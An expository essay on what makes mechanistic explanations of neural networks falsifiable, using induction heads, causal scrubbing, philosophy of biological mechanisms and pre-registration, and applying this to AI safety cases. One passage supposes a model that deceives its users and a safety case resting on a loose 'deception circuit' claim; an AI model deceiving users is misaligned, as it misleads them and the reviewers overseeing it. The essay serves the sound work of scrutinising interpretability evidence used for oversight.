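# What makes a mechanistic explanation of a neural network falsifiable

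## Neural networks, mechanistic claims and safety cases

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network explains some behaviour by identifying parts inside the network, what each part does, and how the parts combine to produce the behaviour. Doctors, physicists and neuroscientists explain complex systems in the same way, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations in neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of the field's definition. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some result that a feasible test could produce. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), requires explanations to yield testable predictions, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper.

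A template, by contrast, is a description loose enough to fit many different mechanisms, and a researcher can fill in its details after seeing the results. It may well be true, but nobody could have found out if it were false.

Neural networks need explaining because nobody designs their inner workings. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A researcher can read every number in a network and rerun any experiment exactly, and still have no usable account of how the network works.

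### What is inside a language model

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers, carried out in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before and passes the results on. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as turning negative values into zero. The output of a part on a given input is its activation, which is a single number for a neuron and a list of numbers (a vector) for larger parts. The weights stay fixed while the network is in use, while the activations change with the input.

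A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over a large amount of text.

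Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a form suited to reverse engineering. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token, and every layer adds its output to this running vector. Layers of neurons, called MLP layers, work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel.

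A head settles where to take information from separately from what to take. At the current position $i$ it computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head puts on that position. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

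where $W_O$ is a matrix of weights. Queries, keys and values can each draw on different earlier parts of the network, and a careful claim about a head has to specify which.

### Features, circuits and ablations

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons tracks, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. In InceptionV1, simple line and curve detectors feed into better curve detectors in the next layers, through weights arranged in the shape of a curve.

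Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem in attention heads. If someone labelled this neuron a "cat detector" after looking at a few photographs of cats, the label would fit everything they had seen but be wrong.

A description of what part of a network does is a hypothesis that needs testing. Olah and colleagues called claims about circuits "very much falsifiable" because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit the weights. They also used their understanding of the curve detectors' algorithm to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about what the whole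 model does.

The most common intervention is ablation, in which a researcher replaces the activation of one part of the network with another value to see whether the behaviour changes. The crudest replacement is zero. A resampling ablation instead uses the part's activation on a different, randomly chosen input, so its output is still ordinary but carries information about the wrong text. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis about a mechanism as a list of the activations one can resample without affecting the behaviour, so a hypothesis with a longer list is bolder.

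### The induction pattern

Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and, some sentences later, breaks off at "Mrs Durs". A language model will predict "ley", because the same sequence occurred before. It need not have met the name in training. The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and Elhage and colleagues worked out how a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers can complete the pattern:

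1. At the first "ley", a head in the first layer copies in information about the token just before it, "urs". This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second "urs", a head in the second layer forms a query from "urs". The key at "ley" now carries "urs" as well, so the two match and the head attends to "ley".
3. The head copies the identity of that token to its output, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

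The second-layer head is an induction head. In general, after [A][B] … [A], the model predicts [B]. The key must be shifted because a head that matched "urs" with "urs" directly would attend one token too early.

Elhage and colleagues then ran such heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which cannot help with random tokens, yet the heads still attended where the theory predicted.

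### Three versions of one claim

Redwood Research studied a model of this kind, with eight heads in each of its two layers, in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Counting from zero, head 1.6 is head 6 of the second layer, and it looks like an induction head. Here are three ways to state what it does:

1. Head 1.6 helps with repetition.
2. Head 1.6 attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token.
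3. On texts that end in a token from a list fixed beforehand, head 1.6 attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, and copies it. Its queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and its keys only on the previous-token head, 0.0. If a researcher replaces everything else that feeds the head with activations from another text, the model keeps at least 80% of the performance that the head contributes. Anything less counts as failure.

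There is evidence for the description "helps with repetition". When the Redwood researchers replaced the outputs of head 1.6 and its near-twin 1.5 with their outputs on unrelated text, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 on examples chosen because induction tends to be useful there. But the same rise would have supported many other accounts. Elhage and colleagues found cruder heads in one-layer models that copy earlier tokens without checking what came before them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that seem to carry the representation of a whole word. Even the previous-token head "helps with repetition", though it only supplies the key. Almost the only result that would count against the description is an ablation that changes nothing, and even then a defender could answer that the head helps with some other sort of repetition.

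The claim about attention is much easier to falsify. If it is true, most of the head's attention at the second "urs" lands on "ley". If the attention lands on "Mr" or the first "urs", or spreads evenly over the text, the claim is false. The Redwood researchers tested head 1.6 on a short text that repeats "Dursley" and found that it attended to the last "ley", as predicted.

The claim still leaves a lot untested. It does not apply where the current token has not occurred before, and in practice such heads then attend to the first token of the text. It sets no threshold for how much attention is enough, or on what share of texts. A head can attend to a token without copying it. The claim also leaves open how the head finds the right place. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available to models that keep position information in the residual stream, which uses arithmetic on positions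 instead of a shifted key. Both algorithms would give the same attention pattern.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tightened the definition of an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They admitted that the earlier work had been "a bit vague on the exact definition" because it had named a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, which excludes a head that merely attends to words likely to come next. They also proposed that in large models these heads complete "fuzzy" patterns, where the earlier token is only similar to the current one. That may be right, but loosening "same" to "similar" lets more results fit, unless the claim fixes the measure of similarity first.

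Each clause of the full claim predicts that a particular replacement will do no harm, and each prediction could fail. If the queries depend only on the token embeddings, then feeding the query path first-layer outputs from another text should not raise the loss. If the keys depend only on head 0.0, then replacing the outputs of the other seven first-layer heads on the key path should not raise it either. The claim also rules out the position-arithmetic algorithm, which gets its keys from elsewhere. Replacing the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 together raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so we can score a loss of 0.213 as 0% and 0.160 as 100%. For this pair, an illustrative pass mark of 80% requires a loss no higher than about 0.171. The Redwood researchers ran very nearly this test, and the claim about queries, keys and values fell well short.

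Fixing the inputs prevents a defender of the claim from later pointing to texts that fit it better. But the claim then rules out nothing about texts that end in other tokens, so a reader should check that it covers the inputs that matter for the intended use.

A loose claim is still an acceptable place to start. *Causal scrubbing* describes a workflow that begins with a hypothesis broad enough to agree with the data, then makes it more specific step by step while checking how much of the behaviour it still explains. It is a mistake to stop at the broad hypothesis and report its agreement with the data as a finding.

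### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Usually, the developer writes the case before a major decision such as releasing a model, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

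The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

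Safety engineers use the term "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues explain as a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everyone had already decided. Buhl and colleagues report a related criticism, that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review.

A mechanistic explanation that could not have failed a test can make a safety case look strong without showing that the model is safe. A developer might argue that a model will not deceive its users because researchers have found the circuit behind deception and it stays inactive in normal use. The reviewer gets diagrams, ablation results and a dozen examples, all of which agree with the explanation. If the claim about the circuit is as loose as "helps with repetition", this agreement was almost certain whether or not the model had some other way to deceive,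 so it should hardly change the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe. The reviewer can't tell from the results alone that the claim was loose, and also needs to see the claim as it was stated before the test and which results would have refuted it.

How precise an explanation needs to be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough explanation may do for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a critical system may need a far more exact one. They add that a mechanistic explanation covers the network, but a company releases a system built around it, with tools, prompts and sometimes several models. This limits what the explanation can support in any safety case.

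Someone making or judging a mechanistic claim can first check whether the explanation names a mechanism or only its outline, then write down the claim and its pass mark before any test. They can test claims about components with causal scrubbing and work out what a partial pass means. For descriptions in words, they can score how well a reader who has only the description predicts the activations. They can then check that a false explanation would score badly on the same test, and look for rival explanations that would pass it. The last step is to decide how much a safety case can rely on the explanation.

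## Judging whether an explanation names a mechanism or only its outline

Biologists were distinguishing mechanisms from outlines long before anyone tried to reverse engineer a neural network, and philosophers have studied how they do it. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a start to a finish. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what those things do. When one neuron signals to another, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a small gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. Releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. "Causing" and "interacting" are too general to describe a mechanism, because someone who knows only that one thing caused another doesn't know what the first thing did.

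### Gaps, sketches and schemas

A full description of a mechanism includes every step from start to finish. If a researcher draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow whose activity nobody can name is a gap. The account of how a two-layer transformer completes "Dursley" has no such gap. If someone asks how the second head finds its match, a researcher can answer that it compares queries with keys, and if they ask how it does that, the answer is matrix multiplication. Machamer and colleagues point out that every field's explanations stop at parts and activities that its researchers regard as unproblematic. Molecular biologists rarely go below molecules and chemical bonds, and a mechanistic explanation of a network likewise doesn't have to list every weight.

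Two early accounts of how cells make proteins show how a missing step affects a claim. Proteins are chains of amino acids in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that correctly showed the energy source and the site of assembly but included no step that put the amino acids in order. Machamer and colleagues call such an account a sketch. A year later James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA has holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding bases, and that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it. His proposal included the ordering step, but it was wrong. Biologists found that DNA sequences differ greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, where most of the RNA is, hardly differs. Such similar RNA was unlikely to have the variety of holes needed to make so many different proteins.

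The same finding did not contradict Zamecnik's diagram, because the diagram left that step blank. A sketch can still be useful, since it shows what remains to be explained. But agreement between a sketch and the data is not evidence about the missing part. Watson's holes also show that an explanation can make a process perfectly understandable and still be false, so a reviewer's feeling of having understood is only weak evidence that the explanation is true.

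A schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism that researchers can fill in with known parts and activities. For example, a biologist can fill in the schema "DNA makes RNA makes protein" with a particular DNA sequence and predict the order of the amino acids before doing the experiment. With a template, by contrast, researchers fill in the details after seeing the results.

Machamer and colleagues also distinguish how abstract a schema is from how widely it applies. "RNA makes protein" holds only for some viruses, yet it is no more detailed than the version that holds for most of life. Similarly, the wording of "Transformers complete repeated patterns by matching on the previous token" doesn't show whether the claim covers one small model or every language model in use.

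### Filler terms

Researchers sometimes mark a gap in an explanation with a question mark or an empty box, but more often they cover it with a word. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) calls such words filler terms and lists "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". Interpretability papers use most of these constantly. A filler term is harmless if everyone remembers that it is a placeholder, or if a known mechanism can take its place, as with "coding" in DNA. It does harm when people forget that a word like "encode" stood for a process nobody had identified. Diagrams can mislead in the same way because boxes and arrows can stand for anything, and neuroscientists use "boxologists" as an insult for colleagues who stop at such diagrams.

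"Represent" doesn't have to remain a filler term. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of the input:

1. The activations carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier trained on them can detect it.
2. The model uses that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the task.
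3. The activations can be wrong. If a researcher patches in activations from an input that has the property, the model becomes more likely to treat an input without the property as if it had it.

Someone who accepts these conditions and writes that a layer "represents harmful intent" is making three claims, any of which could be false. Training the classifier provides evidence for only the first.

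An account without filler terms can still describe the wrong mechanism. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but people don't multiply that way. Craver calls an account of parts that could produce the behaviour a how-possibly model, and an account of the parts that really do produce it a how-actually model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, but matching outputs alone only show that it is a how-possibly model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

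### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

Craver's main case is the action potential, the brief voltage spike with which a neuron signals. At rest, the inside of the cell sits at about −60 to −70 millivolts relative to the outside. In a spike it rises to roughly +35 and then drops back. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current $I$ across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

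$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K\, n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. $V$ is the voltage measured from rest, and each bracket gives the force driving one kind of ion. $G_K$ and $G_{Na}$ are the maximum potassium and sodium conductances. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ lie between 0 and 1, change with voltage and time, and determine what fraction of each conductance is available. When $n$ is 0.5, $n^4$ is about 0.06, so the potassium conductance is about 6% of its maximum.

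The equation reproduced the spike's shape, size, threshold and speed very accurately. Craver nevertheless argues that it did not explain the action potential, and he can cite Hodgkin and Huxley in support. They had chosen the expressions for $n$, $m$ and $h$ because these fitted the measurements and were easy to calculate with. They did have a physical picture in mind, in which $m^3h$ represents three particles that must all move into place while a fourth stays out of the way. But they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, and that "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted the data equally well. They knew that ions crossing the membrane produce the spike, but not how the membrane lets the ions through, and for that step the model used fitted curves instead of a mechanism.

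Filling the gap took decades. In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through gated protein pores, which they called channels. Hille recalled that at scientific meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent colleagues would ask anyone using the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. They were right at the time to treat it as a filler term. That changed when researchers became able to isolate channels, sequence them, record from them one at a time, alter them by mutation and see them under an electron microscope. Craver emphasizes the agreement between these independent methods because each can go wrong in a different way.

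Craver also suggests that a good account should cover more than the behaviour under normal conditions. It should cover what stops the behaviour, such as the poison tetrodotoxin blocking the flow of sodium, and what happens in unnatural laboratory set-ups. It should also cover by-products. For example, when a sodium channel activates, a tiny amount of charge moves across the membrane. This plays no apparent part in signalling, but every serious account of the channel's voltage sensor has to fit it. By-products help distinguish mechanisms because two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour often have different by-products. The equivalent for a network is to ask what else should change inside the model if the explanation is right.

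### Abstraction is different from vagueness

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, thinks Craver has misread the case. Right after their disclaimer, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" the equations fitted. In Levy's view, they had an abstract picture of the membrane and some evidence for it. In this picture, the membrane contains many gates, each either open or closed. Each gate lets through one kind of ion and opens or closes independently of the others, with a probability that depends on the voltage. The picture doesn't specify what the gates are made of. Across thousands of gates, the random switching averages out into the smooth current of the whole cell.

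This picture ruled out some possibilities. Hodgkin and Huxley had looked for the electrical signature that molecules ferrying ions across the membrane would leave, and had not found it. They had also found that temperature affects how fast the conductance rises but not how high it goes, which fits a fixed number of gates that open faster or slower. The picture also implies that a single gate should switch on and off in sudden steps, which could be tested without knowing the structure of a channel. In 1980 Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels that showed these steps, and summing several hundred of the recordings gave a smooth curve like the whole cell's.

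The particle account behind $m^3h$ held up less well. The potassium channel has four subunits, as the fourth power of $n$ had suggested, but they don't cross the membrane as Hodgkin and Huxley had speculated. So Craver is right that the detailed mechanism was a guess, and Levy is right that the abstract one was a testable explanation. Levy also grants that the abstract picture doesn't explain in any depth how a gate opens, which may or may not be a gap, depending on what someone wants explained.

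Levy distinguishes a sketch, which leaves out detail its author would include if it were available, from an abstraction, which leaves out detail because it makes no difference to the question. Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini defend abstraction on similar grounds, arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation omits a great deal. Similarly, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that biologists often leave out the particulars of the parts to show how their organisation produces the behaviour.

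An author's intentions are hard to check, but a reviewer can fill in the missing detail in several ways and see whether the predictions change. Gates made of any material produce the same summed current as long as they are independent and either open or closed, so the abstract claim makes a prediction without the detail. By contrast, "head 1.6 helps with repetition" fits several kinds of head, each of which would produce a different attention pattern. The claim predicts none of these patterns, so any of them would be consistent with it.

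### What a claim rules out

Popper held that a scientific claim has more content the more it rules out. *Evaluating Explanations* measures this as precision, the average log-probability that an explanation assigns to the data if the explanation is true. Suppose a text has ten positions and the question is which one a head will attend to most. A loose explanation gives every position a probability of 0.1, so it scores ln 0.1, or −2.3, whichever position the head attends to most. A tight explanation gives 0.91 to the position it predicts and 0.01 to each of the others. It scores −0.09 if the prediction is right and −4.6, much worse than the loose explanation, if it is wrong. If the tight explanation is true, its average score is about −0.5, which is better than the loose explanation's −2.3.

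A precise claim can still pass a poor test. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo requires a test that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. Suppose researchers test the claim "this head attends to the token after the last occurrence of the current token" on sentences where the token it should attend to always belongs to the only name. A head that looks for names would also pass. Random tokens make a better test because there are no names to find. A reviewer therefore has to check the claim against Popper's standard and the test against Mayo's.

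The physicist David Deutsch adds that good explanations are hard to vary. His example of an easily varied one is the Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A different god with a different grievance would work as well, and if the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have adjusted the story. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the seasons, but it requires them to be opposite in the two hemispheres, so nobody can change that prediction and keep the rest of the explanation.

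*Evaluating Explanations* gives a formula for this. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data given the explanation and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Suppose someone rescues a claim about a head by adding "except after punctuation". If the exception improves the fit by 5 bits and takes 20 bits to state, the score drops by 15, and the exception was a patch. If the exception improves the fit by 40 bits, the original claim was missing something.

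The paper applies the idea to sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features can switch on with little effect on what the model then does, so they work like free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary, or let more features switch on at once, with no justification beyond a better fit. Such explanations are falsifiable but may still be easy to vary.

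The formula compares an explanation only with its near neighbours, so a better but quite different one could exist. It also needs a measure of complexity. *Evaluating Explanations* lists three: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and the paper treats the choice between them as an open problem.

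### A definition for interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi bring several of these ideas together in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. A valid explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself. Reading a chatbot's written chain of reasoning gives a system-level explanation instead.
- It is ontic, meaning that its parts exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
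- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" names real things but gives no steps.
- It is falsifiable.

The ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions correspond closely to Craver's real parts and to the unbroken chain that Machamer and colleagues require. The paper that proposes the definition spends a paragraph explaining each of the first three conditions but none on falsifiability. This omission matters because falsifiability is easy to meet as a yes-or-no condition, and even "helps with repetition" meets it. A good claim differs from that description in how much it rules out and how hard its test was, both of which are matters of degree.

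Some of these degrees come from the companion paper's explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. Besides precision and being hard to vary, they include accuracy on existing data, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed), simplicity, internal consistency, unification (connecting seemingly separate observations) and appeal to general laws. *Evaluating Explanations* treats falsifiability and a causal mechanism as indispensable, and simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between explanations that have both.

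The paper then rates current methods. Sorting a model's inputs into clusters gives falsifiable predictions but no causal mechanism. Circuit analysis does well on falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. The paper rates compact proofs highest. This method turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation allows a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof, or both. As of 2025, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

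These ratings are the authors' judgements about methods, so a particular circuit claim can be sloppy even if circuit analysis as a whole scores well.

### Blaming something else for a failed prediction

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the set-up and the background theory. A failed prediction therefore shows only that at least one of these is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued further that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. If Duhem and Quine are right, no claim about a network is strictly falsifiable.

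A claim about an induction head fails a test if the model does badly once researchers replace the activations that the claim treats as irrelevant. Its defender can answer that the replacements disrupted the model by producing a mixture that never occurs in normal use, that the texts were unrepresentative, or that the loss was the wrong thing to measure. Any of these could be true. According to Machamer and colleagues, biologists facing such a failure first check that the experiment was sound and that the failure repeats. They then look for a fault in the assumed set-up conditions, and only after that do they revise the mechanism, preferably at the one step that seems to be failing.

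The philosopher Imre Lakatos counted such a repair as progress if it predicted something new that turned out to be true, and as a bad sign if it only explained away the failure. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but nobody ever found it, and Newton's theory turned out to be at fault.

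A reviewer can treat excuses in interpretability the same way. If abnormal mixtures of activations are to blame for a failed test, then a gentler replacement, using activations from a very similar text, should do less damage than we would expect if the claim were simply wrong. Someone can test this new prediction the same afternoon, and if it also fails, the reviewer can reject the excuse. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over astronomers here because they can't blame a noisy instrument. Duhem's point still holds, but in practice it means that researchers should list the assumptions a claim's test relies on and test the doubtful ones separately.

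### Which parts count

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that philosophers' standards for good mechanistic explanations fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. She considers why a neuron releases neurotransmitter when it receives neurotransmitter from other neurons, and offers three bad explanations alongside the textbook one. The first cites a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the signal but doesn't cause anything. The second divides the neuron into four chunks, where a change in the first chunk changes the second, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitter. The third follows every atom.

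The four chunks are the hardest to exclude. Craver requires that real parts be detectable by several independent methods, usable to affect other things, present under normal conditions and stable in their properties. He also requires that changing a part can change the whole, and that activating the whole can change the part. Franklin-Hall finds that a quarter of a neuron meets all these requirements, at least on any reading that the mechanists have spelled out. A philosopher who defines the right parts as the ones scientists accept is only reporting what scientists do. Franklin-Hall concludes that the standards are still "promissory notes".

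We can easily build the same thing for a language model by dividing a 48-layer transformer into four blocks of twelve layers. A harmful prompt changes the output of the first block, which changes the output of the second and then the third, and the fourth produces a refusal. Every intervention would confirm this account.

A reviewer, though, can fix most of these problems. The four-block account would hold for any behaviour of any transformer of that depth, so almost no result could count against it, and Popper's standard rules it out without any theory of what a real part is. An intervention rules out the vibration account, because the neuron will go on releasing neurotransmitter if someone holds the membrane still. Franklin-Hall accepts that mechanists may reasonably borrow an account of causation based on interventions, and complains only that this part of the work is then not their own,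 which need not concern a reviewer. The atom-by-atom account corresponds to a printout of every multiplication in the network. It is precise and true, and its only fault is that it's far too complicated.

That last answer relies on a measure of simplicity that the field doesn't have, and Franklin-Hall's objection still holds here. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether the parts of a network should be heads, neurons, combinations of neurons or something else. Heads and neurons are convenient because designers defined them, but a neuron that responds to both cats and cars suggests that the network's own divisions lie elsewhere. Passing every test in this section can show that a claim is true and informative about the parts it names, but not that those were the best parts to choose. Franklin-Hall calls the mechanists' account "a story half-told" but doesn't say that it is mistaken.

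### Five questions, two claims

A reviewer can get a long way with these questions:

1. Where in the network are the parts?
2. Does every verb name an activity, or is it a filler term?
3. Which result would refute the claim, and would the test probably have produced that result if the claim were false?
4. Do the predictions stay the same however someone fills in the missing detail?
5. What else does the test assume, and what will the claim's defenders give up if it fails?

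An invented but typical claim reads, "The middle layers encode whether a request is harmful, and a safety circuit processes this into a refusal." The parts have no defined boundaries. "The middle layers" could be ten layers or thirty, and if an experiment on layers 10 to 20 finds nothing, defenders can move the circuit to layer 25. "Encode" might meet Harding's three conditions, but the claim doesn't require it to, and "processes" covers everything between detection and refusal. Disabling the middle layers and seeing the refusals stop would hardly test the claim, because a model that damaged would probably stop doing most things. The predictions depend on the missing detail. A circuit that reacts to dangerous words would refuse a chemistry teacher's question about explosives, while one that reacts to the user's purpose would answer it.

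For comparison, here is a claim about a two-layer transformer reading random tokens: "At each position, the first layer records which token came just before. When a token occurs a second time, the second layer finds the position whose record matches it and copies the token at that position to the output." This leaves out which heads perform these steps, how the first layer finds the preceding token, and all the weights. In that sense it is as abstract as Hodgkin and Huxley's gates.

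The claim can still fail clearly. If the model reads a text of the form A B … C D … A, where each letter is a random token, it should predict B. If we then swap everything the first layer wrote at the positions of B and D, the claim implies that the record "preceded by A" now sits at D, so the model should predict D. If it still predicts B, either the claim or one of the test's assumptions is false. A model that worked by arithmetic on positions would still predict B, so the swap would probably catch that mistake. The prediction is the same whether one head or three heads keep the records.

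The test assumes that the second layer takes the token it copies from that token's embedding, and researchers should state this in advance. If the layer took the token from the first layer's output instead, the swap would move that information as well. Researchers can check the assumption separately by swapping only the input to the values and leaving the keys alone. If the assumption holds, this should change nothing.

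A real model may well give a result in between. In the two-layer model that Redwood Research studied, a more detailed claim of this kind recovered only part of the performance. If the swap raises the probability of D from 1% to 30% and leaves B at 40%, both sides can say the result supports them unless someone wrote down beforehand what counts as a pass.

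## Writing the claim and its pass mark before the test

Medical researchers and psychologists try to prevent such disputes with pre-registration, which means publicly committing to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project that repeated a set of published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Much of the trouble came from ordinary choices that researchers could make after seeing how the results were turning out, such as which data to exclude or when to stop collecting.

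Vaccaro is concerned about behavioural experiments on AI agents, where another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and nobody sees the runs a researcher leaves out. The same is true of most experiments on a model's internals.

### Eight things to fix

Someone who tests a claim about a mechanism should fix eight things before seeing any result. For each one, the right-hand column gives a reply that a defender can make after a failed test if the claim left that item open.

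| Fix in advance | Reply available if it is open |
|---|---|
| The behaviour | "The head handles a different sort of repetition." |
| The inputs covered | "It works on texts that contain names." |
| The part of the network | "The real circuit is one layer later." |
| The role of that part | "It doesn't copy the token, but it does help." |
| The intervention | "Setting activations to zero was too crude. With averages it looks fine." |
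| The metric | "The probability barely moved, but the right token rose from tenth place to second." |
| The comparison | "It still beats a random set of heads." |
| The result that counts as failure | "Recovering 40% is a lot for a model this complicated." |

Any of these replies may be true, but each is a new claim that needs to be tested on results other than the ones that suggested it. A reviewer can apply the rule from the audit prompt in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that a requirement counts as unmet whenever the evidence for it is missing or unclear.

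Researchers easily forget to state a part's role, because a successful intervention seems to reveal it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance, where changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the part does. When neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down because the silencing disturbs other circuits downstream, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The later parts of a language model can also make up for some of the loss when researchers ablate an attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state the operation a part performs, then derive where the effect should appear, which quantities should change and which should stay the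 same.

Interventions involve more choices than most readers would guess. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a part's whole output or only what one later part receives
- what to replace it with
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the right information or restore it
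- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same choices.

These choices change what a circuit has to do to pass. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers can run the model on a version with other names and restore the original activations inside the circuit. An incomplete circuit may pass this test, because information about the original names can still travel along connections that the claim leaves out. If researchers instead run the original sentence and replace the activations outside the circuit, those connections can't carry that information, and the same circuit may fail.

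The metric matters too. The best-known study of this task measured the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John". If an ablation lowers both scores equally, the gap stays the same and the circuit gets 100%, even if the model now prefers another word.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits for this task in a standard model and in one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. Recovering 70% of the behaviour took 512 connections in the standard model and 1,000 in the robust one, while recovering 95% took 16,000 and 2,000 respectively. Anyone free to choose the pass mark afterwards could therefore report either model as having the smaller circuit. The paper gives results at five levels but disregards comparisons below 85%, because at those levels neither set of connections reproduces the behaviour well enough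 to count as a circuit.

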